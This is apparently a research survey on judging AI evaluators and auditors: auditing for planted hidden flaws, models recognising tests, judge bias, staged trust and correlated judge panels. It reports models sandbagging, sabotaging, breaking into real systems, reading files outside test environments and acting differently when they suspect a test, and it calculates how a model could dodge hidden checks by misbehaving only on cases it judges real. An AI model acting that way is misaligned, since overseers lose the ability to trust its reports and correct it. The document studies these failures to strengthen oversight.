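The last column overstates how well the agent would do in practice. The agent always made ten guesses, even when it had found nothing, so people would have to pick out the right one. The experiment also didn't measure the false alarms the agent would raise by making ten guesses about a sound model.

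Tools that succeeded on one kind of model often did not succeed on another. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, while the hardest had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An overseer who tested the best tool only on the easiest models would expect it to miss about one flaw in seven, but it would miss most of the flaws in the hardest models.

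The agent's success also depended on the kind of flaw. With ordinary chat, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, it found the tendency to agree in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37, because it relied too much on the reports and explored less on its own. A new tool can therefore make an auditor worse at finding flaws it used to find easily.

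*PROBE* (2026) describes an AI auditor trained to find ways in which other AI agents break their operators' rules, and separates its results on new targets from those on new tasks. The auditor's advantage over a fixed set of tests was 11-fold on the kind of model it had trained against and 8-fold on a model family it had never seen. On a customer-service benchmark from other researchers, training raised the number of violations it found in 50 conversations from 13 to 29, but the number of rules involved rose only from two to three out of ten. Counting violations alone would therefore have made the auditor look much more thorough than it was.

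### How well planted flaws stand in for real ones

An auditor tested on large, obvious flaws may earn too good a record. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's scores almost perfectly separated models with their safety behaviour removed from intact ones, but few real flaws would be so obvious. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that checks run on a model after researchers plant a flaw in it help predict how much an audit will reveal. Among medical models with a planted gender bias, audits revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their normal conversational ability. A subtle flaw in a polished commercial model could be harder to find than the flaws in either study.

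Some planted flaws may barely exist, which would make an auditor look worse than it is. Before using 13 smaller models from AuditBench, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each one clearly showed its documented behaviour and showed it much more often than the original model. Only seven passed, so an auditor that reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might have been right. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, which all showed their behaviours more than the original did, though some showed them more strongly than others.

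Human help can greatly improve an audit. Anthropic tested its own audit on three models trained to sabotage their users and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with AI tools told the two groups apart, while the automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and three is a small sample. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could find models that deliberately underperform, also concluded that people were still better at this than automated agents. It used ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate.

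A company whose audits went well with people involved would need to test the automated version on a new set of planted flaws to learn what it misses. It would learn most by planting them in copies of the model it is about to release, since AuditBench found such large differences between types of model.

A real model might also behave well because it recognises the audit as a test. In an experiment published by Anthropic, researchers gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. The audits' realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target models' rate of cheating on their tasks did not change significantly. At least in that experiment, the less realistic audits do not seem to have hidden much cheating.

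## Could an evaluator earn a good record and still fail where nobody can check?

An evaluator's record can include only cases where somebody knows the right answer. But people most want help with questions they can't answer themselves, such as whether a plan for controlling a more capable AI would work. An overseer who doubts an old record can usually pay experts for fresh labels, but there may be no expert who can label a question like this.

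### Why a longer record may not help

Suppose overseers consider three possibilities for a new judge. The table uses invented numbers to show the judge's error rates under each possibility, and how likely the overseers think each one is before and after they learn that the judge made two mistakes in 100 checked cases.

| Possibility | Errors on cases people can check | Errors on cases they can't | Probability before | Probability after |
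|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable everywhere | 2% | 2% | 60% | 86% |
| Reliable only when checked | 2% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Mediocre everywhere | 20% | 20% | 30% | almost 0 |

A mediocre judge would do this well less than once in 10 million tries, so the record practically rules out a mediocre judge. But the record would be exactly the same under either of the other two possibilities, so the odds between them stay at 6 to 1 whether the judge has passed 100 checks or a million.

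A good record even raises the probability that the judge is reliable only when checked, from 10% to 14%, because such a judge is as likely to produce a good record as a reliable one. The record is still useful because it lowers the expected error rate on uncheckable cases from 12.2% to 8.9%, but more checks of the same kind can't lower it further. As with φ, the remaining doubt depends on what the overseers believed at the start.

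### Evidence that can tell the two apart

Overseers need evidence that a judge would be unlikely to produce if it were reliable only on questions that seem checkable. One source is a check the judge can't predict. Suppose experts spend months working out the answers to ten questions that seemed uncheckable, and the judge can't tell these from the rest. A reliable judge gets all ten right 82% of the time, while a judge that is reliable only on questions that seem checkable does so 0.1% of the time. If all ten verdicts are correct, the probability that the judge is the unreliable kind falls from 14% to 0.02%.

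This depends heavily on keeping the checks secret. The next table shows how much doubt remains if the judge recognises some of the hidden checks and is careful on those.

| Share of hidden checks the judge recognises | Doubt after 10 correct verdicts | Doubt after 50 correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| Half | 1.0% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| All | 14.3% | 14.3% |

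The safest approach is to let the judge work on real cases, then check a random sample of them after it has given its verdicts. A real case chosen afterwards can't contain the kind of clues that can reveal an artificial test. The judge might still recognize a question that nobody could answer, and realize that no random audit will include it.

Overseers can also test a judge on questions that nobody can check yet but whose answers will become known later. For example, a judge can predict whether a research project will succeed, and overseers can score the prediction in two years. But this is slow, and questions that resolve within two years may be easier than those that stay open for decades. A capable judge might also guess which questions will be resolved.

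The importance of keeping checks secret depends on why an evaluator would fail on unchecked cases. If it lacks the skill for harder questions, an open test on hard questions with known answers would help reveal the problem. If it behaves well because it expects a check, only an unexpected check will reveal the problem.

### Does skill on easy cases extend to hard ones?

*OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges were about 90% accurate overall but did much worse on a harder set built around failed attempts whose records look like successes. On that set, the two best judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correctly identified only about 70% of successes and 70% of failures. The most lenient judges accepted almost every failure.

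The researchers built the hard set from the kind of case judges tended to get wrong, so scores were bound to drop. But the ranking also changed, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each moving up several places. An overseer choosing among middling judges by overall accuracy could therefore have picked the wrong one for hard cases. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell if an answer follows instructions, found a similar gap. Strong judges scored around 90% on its easy cases, but even commercial models struggled on its hard ones.

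*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer to the situation where no answer exists, because its judge trained another model without access to the answer key. On a full set of 5,584 mathematics problems, training with the judge worked as well as training with the answer key. When the researchers used only the 1,758 problems that the model had solved at most three times in eight tries, the judge's reward was weaker than the answer key, and the model learned more slowly from it. The judge was still useful on these hard problems, but less so than the first result alone would have led someone to expect.

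Studies of models that solve problems, rather than grade them, disagree about whether skill transfers from hard problems to easy ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five levels scored 52% on the hardest, while one trained on the hardest scored 94.5% on the easiest. The 52% is only partly a result of the training, because hard problems are hard for any model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that transfer was limited both ways, and that models trained on the hardest questions sometimes got worse at easy ones. An overseer therefore shouldn't replace all the easy cases in a test with hard ones.

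All these hard cases had known answers. Overseers can sort such cases by difficulty and see how quickly a judge's accuracy falls. If accuracy is 97% on easy cases, 93% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones, they shouldn't expect 97% on even harder questions, but they can only guess how far it will fall. Some questions can't be checked for reasons other than difficulty, for instance because they concern a system that doesn't exist yet, and a trend based on difficulty may not apply to them.

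### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. A random test transcript scored higher than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

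A model with an 89% result could defeat hidden checks without recognising every test, by misbehaving only when it was most confident that a case was real. If the scores for test and real cases follow bell curves of equal width, such a model could misbehave on about 28% of real cases but only 1% of tests. With the same 1% rate on tests, a model at 76% could misbehave on about 9% of real cases. Ten hidden checks would have only about a 10% chance of catching either model.

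These figures measure a model's ability to spot a test when asked to look for one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures this ability separately from how often models raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Models may also suspect a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations.

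It is hard to tell how aware a particular model is that it is being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5 with three methods. Two read the model's internal activity, and the third asked the model how likely it thought it was that it was being tested. All three indicated high awareness in the company's audits, but their results agreed only weakly. Awareness was lowest in audits based on real coding sessions, though two of the three measures still showed more of it there than in real use.

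### Do they behave differently when they suspect a test?

Mythos 5 sometimes worked out what a test was for and acted on it. In one scenario, a patient's prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, was ten times the normal dose. The model called the situation a "classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour would be, and decided to report the problem without intervening. The test can't show whether it would have done the same for a real patient.

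Researchers suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness that it is being tested, then rerun the test to see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this, several kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. A larger change would have been likely if the model had been hiding serious misconduct and the method had really removed its suspicion. But Anthropic warns that the suppressed signals may also carry other things, such as a friendly tone.

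Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual level for other text, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests. About half of the drop in refusals occurred because these neurons also contribute directly to refusing. The missing statements about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. An experiment that suppresses test awareness can therefore greatly overstate how much that awareness affects behaviour.

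A test's perceived purpose can also affect a model's behavior. In Zhuang and Aranguri's *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. Inserting one of these descriptions at the start of the model's reasoning moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases, so the perceived purpose probably caused some of the difference.

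Other results are more reassuring. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of the two models where researchers tried it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models that do behave differently when they suspect a test may be trying to please the researchers rather than pursuing a hidden goal. In one open model, strengthening features linked to flattery raised test awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming did. The motive matters for fixing the model, but a judge that wants to please its examiners could still be more careful when it expects them to check its work.

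The concern already affects practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

### Do these findings apply to models acting as judges?

Most of this research concerns models that answer requests or carry out tasks. The closest experiment on judges is in *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which had three open-weight judges grade 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Sometimes the judges also read a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people. In the most extreme result, a DeepSeek-R1 judge flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful answers without such a sentence and 23.3% when told about the release.

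That result is the largest of many, so luck probably exaggerates it. In the full results for the two safety benchmarks, the judges became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. The average drop in flags works out at about 1.6 percentage points, less than the 2.2 to 3.5 points given in the paper's summary, and nearly all of it came from one benchmark. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so overseers who read its explanations would probably not have noticed the bias.

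The judges don't seem to have been trying to protect the graded models, because the promise of a wide release made them about as lenient as the threat of a shutdown did. The experiment shows that a judge's verdicts can depend on something other than the answer it is grading. But Gupta and colleagues varied what the judges believed about the graded model's future, and to test for the strategic failure directly, researchers would have to vary whether a judge expects anyone to check its verdicts.

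Claude Mythos 5.1, a current frontier model, shows a similar but tiny effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model graded transcripts of bad behaviour 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. A bias this small would hardly matter for most verdicts, but a model can have a larger bias outside the transcripts it was tested on.

### The argument over "passing the buck"

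In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer considered this problem in an essay, "How might we safely pass the buck to AI?". AI companies plan to have AI do much of their safety research, and people will eventually be unable to check it all. Clymer argued that people could still trust AI agents that look competent and safe in tests similar to the real work, as long as they are not faking good behaviour. Those agents would build and test slightly more capable successors, which would do the same. For example, many copies of an AI that can do three months of research work might together build one that can do six months, and so on up to decades.

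Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He imagined a research funder that holds essay contests about its own mistakes and always awards a prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on the judges' choices would learn to write reassuring essays. People can train an AI to find solutions they can verify, but when they can't verify them, the AI learns to exploit flaws in their checking, much as it exploits flaws in a reward model.

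Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) replies that graders don't need to know the right conclusion. They can reward good habits of reasoning, such as noticing important uncertainties and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. They can practise on topics where they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. To test this, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 from the AI agents and see whether they forecast better than people do, or rediscover the main research results of 2020 to 2025.

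Clymer's claim about small steps has some support. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that was updated alongside the model it graded improved from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard comparisons, where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. But a step that looks small may be large for the evaluator. The judge of freelance work described earlier gave older models roughly the right success rate, but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the right rate.

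Small errors could also add up. If each generation of AI has a 98% chance of passing on its good behaviour intact, that behaviour has an 82% chance of surviving ten handovers and a 49% chance of surviving 35. Clymer answers that errors needn't accumulate, because agents could notice and repair them at each step, but admits to not knowing whether this would happen in practice.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for questions that will never have a checkable answer. The evidence is more encouraging for other hard questions. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a judge without the answers was a weaker guide on hard problems but still somewhat useful. But that judge worked on mathematics, where each step of a solution follows strict rules. Arguments about how a future AI will behave have far fewer steps that anyone can verify, so the result gives only limited support to Clymer's idea of grading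 the reasoning.

The test on withheld research is the best part of the proposal, because it checks original work against answers that already exist. It would reveal agents that aren't good enough, but it has two weaknesses. A model trained only on material from before 2020 is a different model from the one developers want to use, so its record wouldn't automatically carry over. And as a commenter on Clymer's post pointed out, an agent might be able to tell original research from work that people know how to grade. Preventing this could require hiding so much knowledge from the agent that it would no longer be a good researcher.

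Clymer conceded that the plan fails if the agents are seriously misaligned from the start, for instance if they are only pretending to cooperate, so developers would have to rule this out separately. Critics replied that if developers train an AI until their detector stops finding signs of deception, they may only have taught it to hide deception better. Clymer suggested checking whether the deception was gone with a second detector that played no part in the training. This would help if the two detectors have different weaknesses.

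For current models, the best evidence comes from what happened after release. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that earlier Claude models had behaved in real use broadly as its tests had led it to expect, which counts against a large gap between tested and untested behaviour. By September, Anthropic was reporting that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, had caught its models' recent break-ins to real systems and a milder case in which a model read files outside its test environment. People could discover those failures because they left traces in computer systems, but an evaluator's wrong verdict on a question nobody can answer might leave no trace.

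## How much weight should overseers give a verdict in a new regime?

An overseer can accept a verdict, pay someone to check it, or ignore it. The best choice depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what a check would cost.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a verdict is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong verdict, and c the cost of a check. If a check catches every mistake in time, the overseer should accept a verdict unchecked only when

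p × C < c.

In the earlier example of a judge moved to a new kind of task, the expected error rate was 4.8% before any fresh labels and 2.1% after ten fresh labels confirmed the judge's verdicts. The table shows the expected loss from accepting one verdict unchecked, where a check counts as a loss of 1.

| Expected error rate | Loss if a mistake costs 40 | Loss if a mistake costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
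| 4.8% | 1.9 (check) | 48 (check) |
| 2.1% | 0.8 (accept) | 21 (check) |

The break-even error rate, c/C, is 2.5% in the first column and 0.1% in the second. This judge's error rate was 2% even in its old regime, so fresh labels could never justify accepting its verdicts unchecked when a mistake costs 1,000.

The rule treats each verdict separately, but checking one verdict also helps overseers judge how reliable the others are. Suppose 1,000 verdicts are coming and a mistake is as bad as having to do 40 checks. Measured in checks, the average loss would be 1,920 if the overseers accepted every verdict and 1,000 if they checked every one. If they check ten, then accept the rest if all ten are right and check the rest otherwise, the average loss is about 885. Even when they accept the rest, they should check a small random sample to find out whether the judge has become worse.

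Missed dangers and false alarms need separate calculations. Suppose the earlier evaluator, which catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, is used where each bad output let through causes a loss of 1,000. When 0.1% of outputs are bad, about one unflagged output in 20,000 is bad. The expected loss from accepting an unflagged output is 0.05, so the overseer can accept it without a check. When 10% of outputs are bad, about one unflagged output in 180 is bad. The expected loss rises to 5.6, and the overseer needs to check each one. A change in the base rate can reverse the decision even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

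At very high stakes, the main danger is often that the estimate of p is wrong. As with the expert who was 99% sure of a low failure rate, the remaining doubt can make up nearly all of the risk. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion, with a worst case of one in a thousand if that claim is false. The expected rate could then be as high as about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. If a mistake cost a million and a check cost 1, an overseer who believed the claim would skip the check, while one who allowed for the doubt would put the expected loss without it at up to 10 and pay for the check.

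Accident-free operation reduces this doubt slowly. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. The assessor needs about 1,000 uses without an accident before the upper limit on the expected failure rate falls to one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, to give such estimates some basis in experience.

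### Should old results count for less?

Overseers who expect gradual change can let old results fade. After each checked case, they update the judge's estimated error rate:

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest result,

where the latest result is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct verdict. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a result that is j cases old has γ^j times the weight of the latest one. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 gives an effective memory of 100 cases.

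A longer memory makes the estimate steadier but slower to react. The table describes a judge whose true error rate jumps from 2% to 30%. Noise is the standard deviation of the estimate before the jump.

| γ | Memory | Noise | Checked cases until the estimate is halfway to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 cases | 3.2 points | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 cases | 1.0 point | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 cases | 0.3 points | 693 |

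With the shortest memory, a single mistake raises the estimated error rate by almost ten percentage points, so false alarms are common. With the longest, the judge could make about 200 mistakes on checked cases before the estimate was halfway to the new rate. The delay is much longer in practice because experts check only some verdicts. If they check one in 100, an estimate with a memory of 100 cases takes about 6,900 verdicts to get halfway.

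Discounting old results works badly after a sudden break because, as the two-regime calculation showed, no quantity of old results can remove the doubt about the change itself. Suppose an overseer halves the weight of all old results whenever the judge gets a new version. A clean record of 300 cases then counts as 150, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%, which seems suitably cautious. But a clean record of 30,000 cases counts as 15,000, which gives a bound of 0.02%, and that is far too low. After a known break, overseers should estimate φ and collect fresh labels.

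### Following the best judge when the best one changes

If an overseer always follows whichever of several judges has the best record, a judge with a long good record can stay in the lead long after it has become worse. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) proposed algorithms for this situation, the best known of which is fixed share.

Each judge has a weight, and the overseer follows the weighted vote. When ground truth arrives, the overseer cuts the weight of every judge that was wrong, for example by half, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Every judge then gives up a small share α of its weight, which the others divide equally. With n judges, a judge whose weight was w after the rescaling ends up with

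(1 − α) × w + α × (1 − w)/(n − 1).

Sharing stops any judge's weight from shrinking to almost nothing. In this made-up example, judge A is right and judge B is wrong on ten cases, and then they swap. The table shows B's weight with no sharing and with α = 5%.

| Stage | No sharing | 5% sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After A is right ten times | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Then B is right once | 0.2% | 21% |
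| B is right twice | 0.4% | 36% |
| B is right three times | 0.8% | 52% |

B takes the lead after three cases with sharing and after 11 without it. If A had been right 100 times before the change, B would still need only three cases with sharing, but 101 without it. The drawback of sharing is that B keeps almost a tenth of the weight while A is the better judge.

Herbster and Warmuth compared their method with someone who knew in advance which adviser to follow and when to switch. Over ℓ cases with k switches among n advisers, the extra loss grows no faster than

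k ln n + k ln(ℓ/k),

apart from a constant factor. For a fixed number of switches, the second term grows very slowly as the cases accumulate. The guarantee is relative to the advisers available, so it gives no protection if all the judges become worse at the same time.

*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) tried fixed share on forecasts of hard-drive failures, scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to what happened. On quarterly forecasts, fixed share beat the best single forecaster, chosen with hindsight, by 394 to 420 units, as long as the share was not too small. Switching to whichever forecaster had the best record so far did worse than the hindsight choice, by 58 units on quarterly forecasts and 408 on yearly ones.

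Some of the gain came from blending the forecasts rather than from following changes. Even the best sequence of forecasters with three switches, also chosen with hindsight, gained only 355 units on the quarterly forecasts. Hard drives are also a favourable case because a drive's failure is soon obvious. Both discounting and fixed share update only on cases with ground truth, so they can't help with a judge whose mistakes are discovered years later, if ever.

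### Extending trust in stages

Companies often introduce a risky system on a small scale, then use it more widely if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast use can safely expand. Their method requires one prior belief, the probability P that the system can never cause the kind of accident in question.

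Suppose the system has handled T cases without an accident, and the overseer wants to know the chance that it will handle another k × T. Under the least favourable prior consistent with P, that chance is the smallest value, over all x from 0 to 1, of

[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x].

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T cases. The result depends on P and k but not on T, so doubling the clean record doubles the amount of future use it supports, which Bishop and colleagues call the confidence horizon. The table applies their figures to a record of 1,000 clean cases.

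| Prior confidence that the accident can't happen | Further cases with 95% confidence of no accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 75% | 600 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |
| 95% | no limit |

The horizon depends heavily on P, the overseer's starting confidence. An overseer who starts at 95% can claim 95% confidence with no record, while one who starts at 50% can't claim it even for a further stretch as long as the trial so far.

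An overseer might be 92% confident that a judge screening for instructions on making weapons never approves any. If experts check the judge's first 100 relevant cases and find no mistake, the overseer can rely on it for 500 more. If those are clean too, the next stage can cover 3,000 cases, and the one after that 18,000. Each stage has at most a 5% chance of a serious mistake, but the total risk across all stages is at most 8%, the probability the overseer gave at the start to the judge ever making one.

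Expansion shortens the horizon quickly. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five self-driving industrial vehicles for two years without an accident. With k = 5, these 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, which is ten years for a fleet of five. But if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

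Utah is reducing physician review in three stages for an AI that prescribes acne treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lets the company depart from the methods in its proposal only if all parties sign an amendment, which makes an unannounced change less likely. The stages can still miss rare harm, because a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

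### Where staged trust fails

The calculation holds only if the failure rate stays the same. If developers replace the judge's model after 3,600 clean cases, the assurance about the 18,000 cases in the next stage applies only to the old version. Overseers should then return to an earlier stage unless they have good evidence that the new version is no worse. Expansion can itself change the regime, since a larger service attracts new kinds of users, including some who try to fool the judge. Bishop and colleagues give the simpler example of a test fleet that operates only in summer, so its record doesn't show how the vehicles will perform in winter.

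Errors that surface late are just as dangerous, because the stages grow so fast. Suppose the four stages of 100, 500, 3,000 and 18,000 cases each last a month, and a mistake takes three months to come to light. At the end of the fourth month, the overseer has relied on the judge 21,600 times but has outcomes for only the first 100 cases. Only cases old enough for a mistake to have appeared should count towards the next stage. The record would still look clean at every stage if mistakes never came to light, or if the judge were careful only when it expected a check.

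The method also does not suit a judge that makes ordinary mistakes, because a single accident proves that the system can fail, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to an early accident in a system that should almost never have one. For routine grading, overseers can still expand a judge's use in stages, but they need to track its error rate instead of waiting for the first mistake.

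### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Another way to gain confidence in a new regime is to ask several judges. If k judges have the same accuracy and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, their average is as informative as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 1.7 here.

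A unanimous vote is much less reliable when the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose five judges are each right 85% of the time. If their errors were independent, about one unanimous verdict in 5,800 would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.6, about one in 14 would be wrong, according to a standard model in which some cases are harder than others for every judge. If a mistake is 40 times as bad as having to do a check, the overseer should accept the verdict when errors are independent and check it when they are this correlated.

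Asking the same judge repeatedly adds the least information. Yang and colleagues had the same judge vote several times with some randomness, and found that the votes' errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar. Five votes from a MiniMax judge therefore count as only 1.3 or 1.4 independent votes. The statistical model in which difficulty varies predicted the accuracy of these juries to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

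Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, correcting for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judges were also too generous to models that resembled them. For instance, a Qwen judge estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Accuracy explained part of the pattern across nine judges and 39 models, but similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65 after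 the researchers controlled for it. The researchers say they haven't shown that similarity causes the generosity, and they measured similarity with multiple-choice questions.

Shared mistakes can make a panel of judges much less informative than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made all nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, barely more than the 2.0 from the first five.

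All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), and on a second set of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings, and panels may do better on clearer questions.

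*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of small open models with panels of frontier models on choosing the better of two answers. The table shows results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, and its last column gives majority accuracy on 300 safety-related pairs. The ten open judges were five models with two prompts each, and the mixed panel used one prompt per model.

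| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy | Majority accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 open judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% | 66% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% | 65% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% | 68% |
| All 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% | 67% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% | 71% |

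The GPT, Claude and Grok judges shared more of their errors than three Google models did, even though they came from three different companies. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors were barely correlated between frontier and open models, with an average correlation of 0.07 on RewardBench.

The effective number measures the judges' independence, not their skill. The open panel was worth almost four independent votes, but its judges were weak, and the majority vote was wrong or tied 40% of the time. The mixed panel had the highest majority accuracy only on the safety pairs, although the paper's introduction makes the claim without that limit. On RewardBench, the three-company panel did slightly better. An overseer should therefore add a weaker judge only if labelled cases from the new regime show that it corrects mistakes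 the stronger ones share.

Sophisticated voting rules have not solved the problem of shared errors. In Kohli's tests, established methods of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to these errors, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues built a system that used 100 labelled cases to choose among four voting rules, and it chose a plain majority vote on all eight outside sets of factual questions.

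### The cost of too little trust

Overseers who discard an old record have to establish the judge's accuracy from nothing. If a mistake costs 40 and a check costs 1, they want an error rate below 2.5%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 120 correct labels in a row. A judge with a true error rate of 2% is good enough, but it would pass this test only 9% of the time. The overseers who kept the old record and set φ at 0.9 needed ten correct labels to reach an expected error rate of 2.1%. An expected error rate below 2.5% is a less demanding standard than 95% confidence, but it is the standard the cost rule requires.

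Sometimes the alternative to an automated evaluator is no review, rather than careful human review. Anthropic's system screened about a billion agent actions in August 2026. Spending one minute on each would have occupied about 100,000 full-time reviewers for the month, so without the automated screen, nobody would have checked most of them.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which the simple cost rule ignores. Suppose a reviewer corrects a share d of the judge's wrong verdicts but also overturns a share f of its right ones. The error rate after review is

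p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f.

If a reviewer corrects d = 90% of wrong verdicts and wrongly overturns f = 3% of correct ones, review reduces an error rate of 4.8% to 3.3%. If a mistake costs 40, this saves about 0.6 per verdict, which is less than the check costs. If a mistake costs 1,000, it saves about 15, and the check is well worth it. But the same reviewer would raise an error rate of 2.1% to 3.1%, so a check would do harm however much a mistake costs. Review reduces errors only when the initial error rate p is above f/(d + f), or 3.2% here.

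If a second reviewer had to agree before anyone overturned a verdict, and the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, they would correct 81% of the judge's errors and overturn fewer than one right verdict in 1,000. The error rate would fall from 2.1% to about 0.5%. But human errors can also be correlated. By Kohli's measure, groups of people provided the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions, more than the AI panel's 2.2 to 2.5.

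Whether a person improves on the AI judge depends on the task. Yang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each agreed with the other human labels. On PandaLM's general instructions, people scored 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, so a human check would probably catch many mistakes. On 200 answers to technical questions, people scored 0.56 and the best judge 0.62, so a single reviewer might well replace the judge's verdict with a less reliable one.

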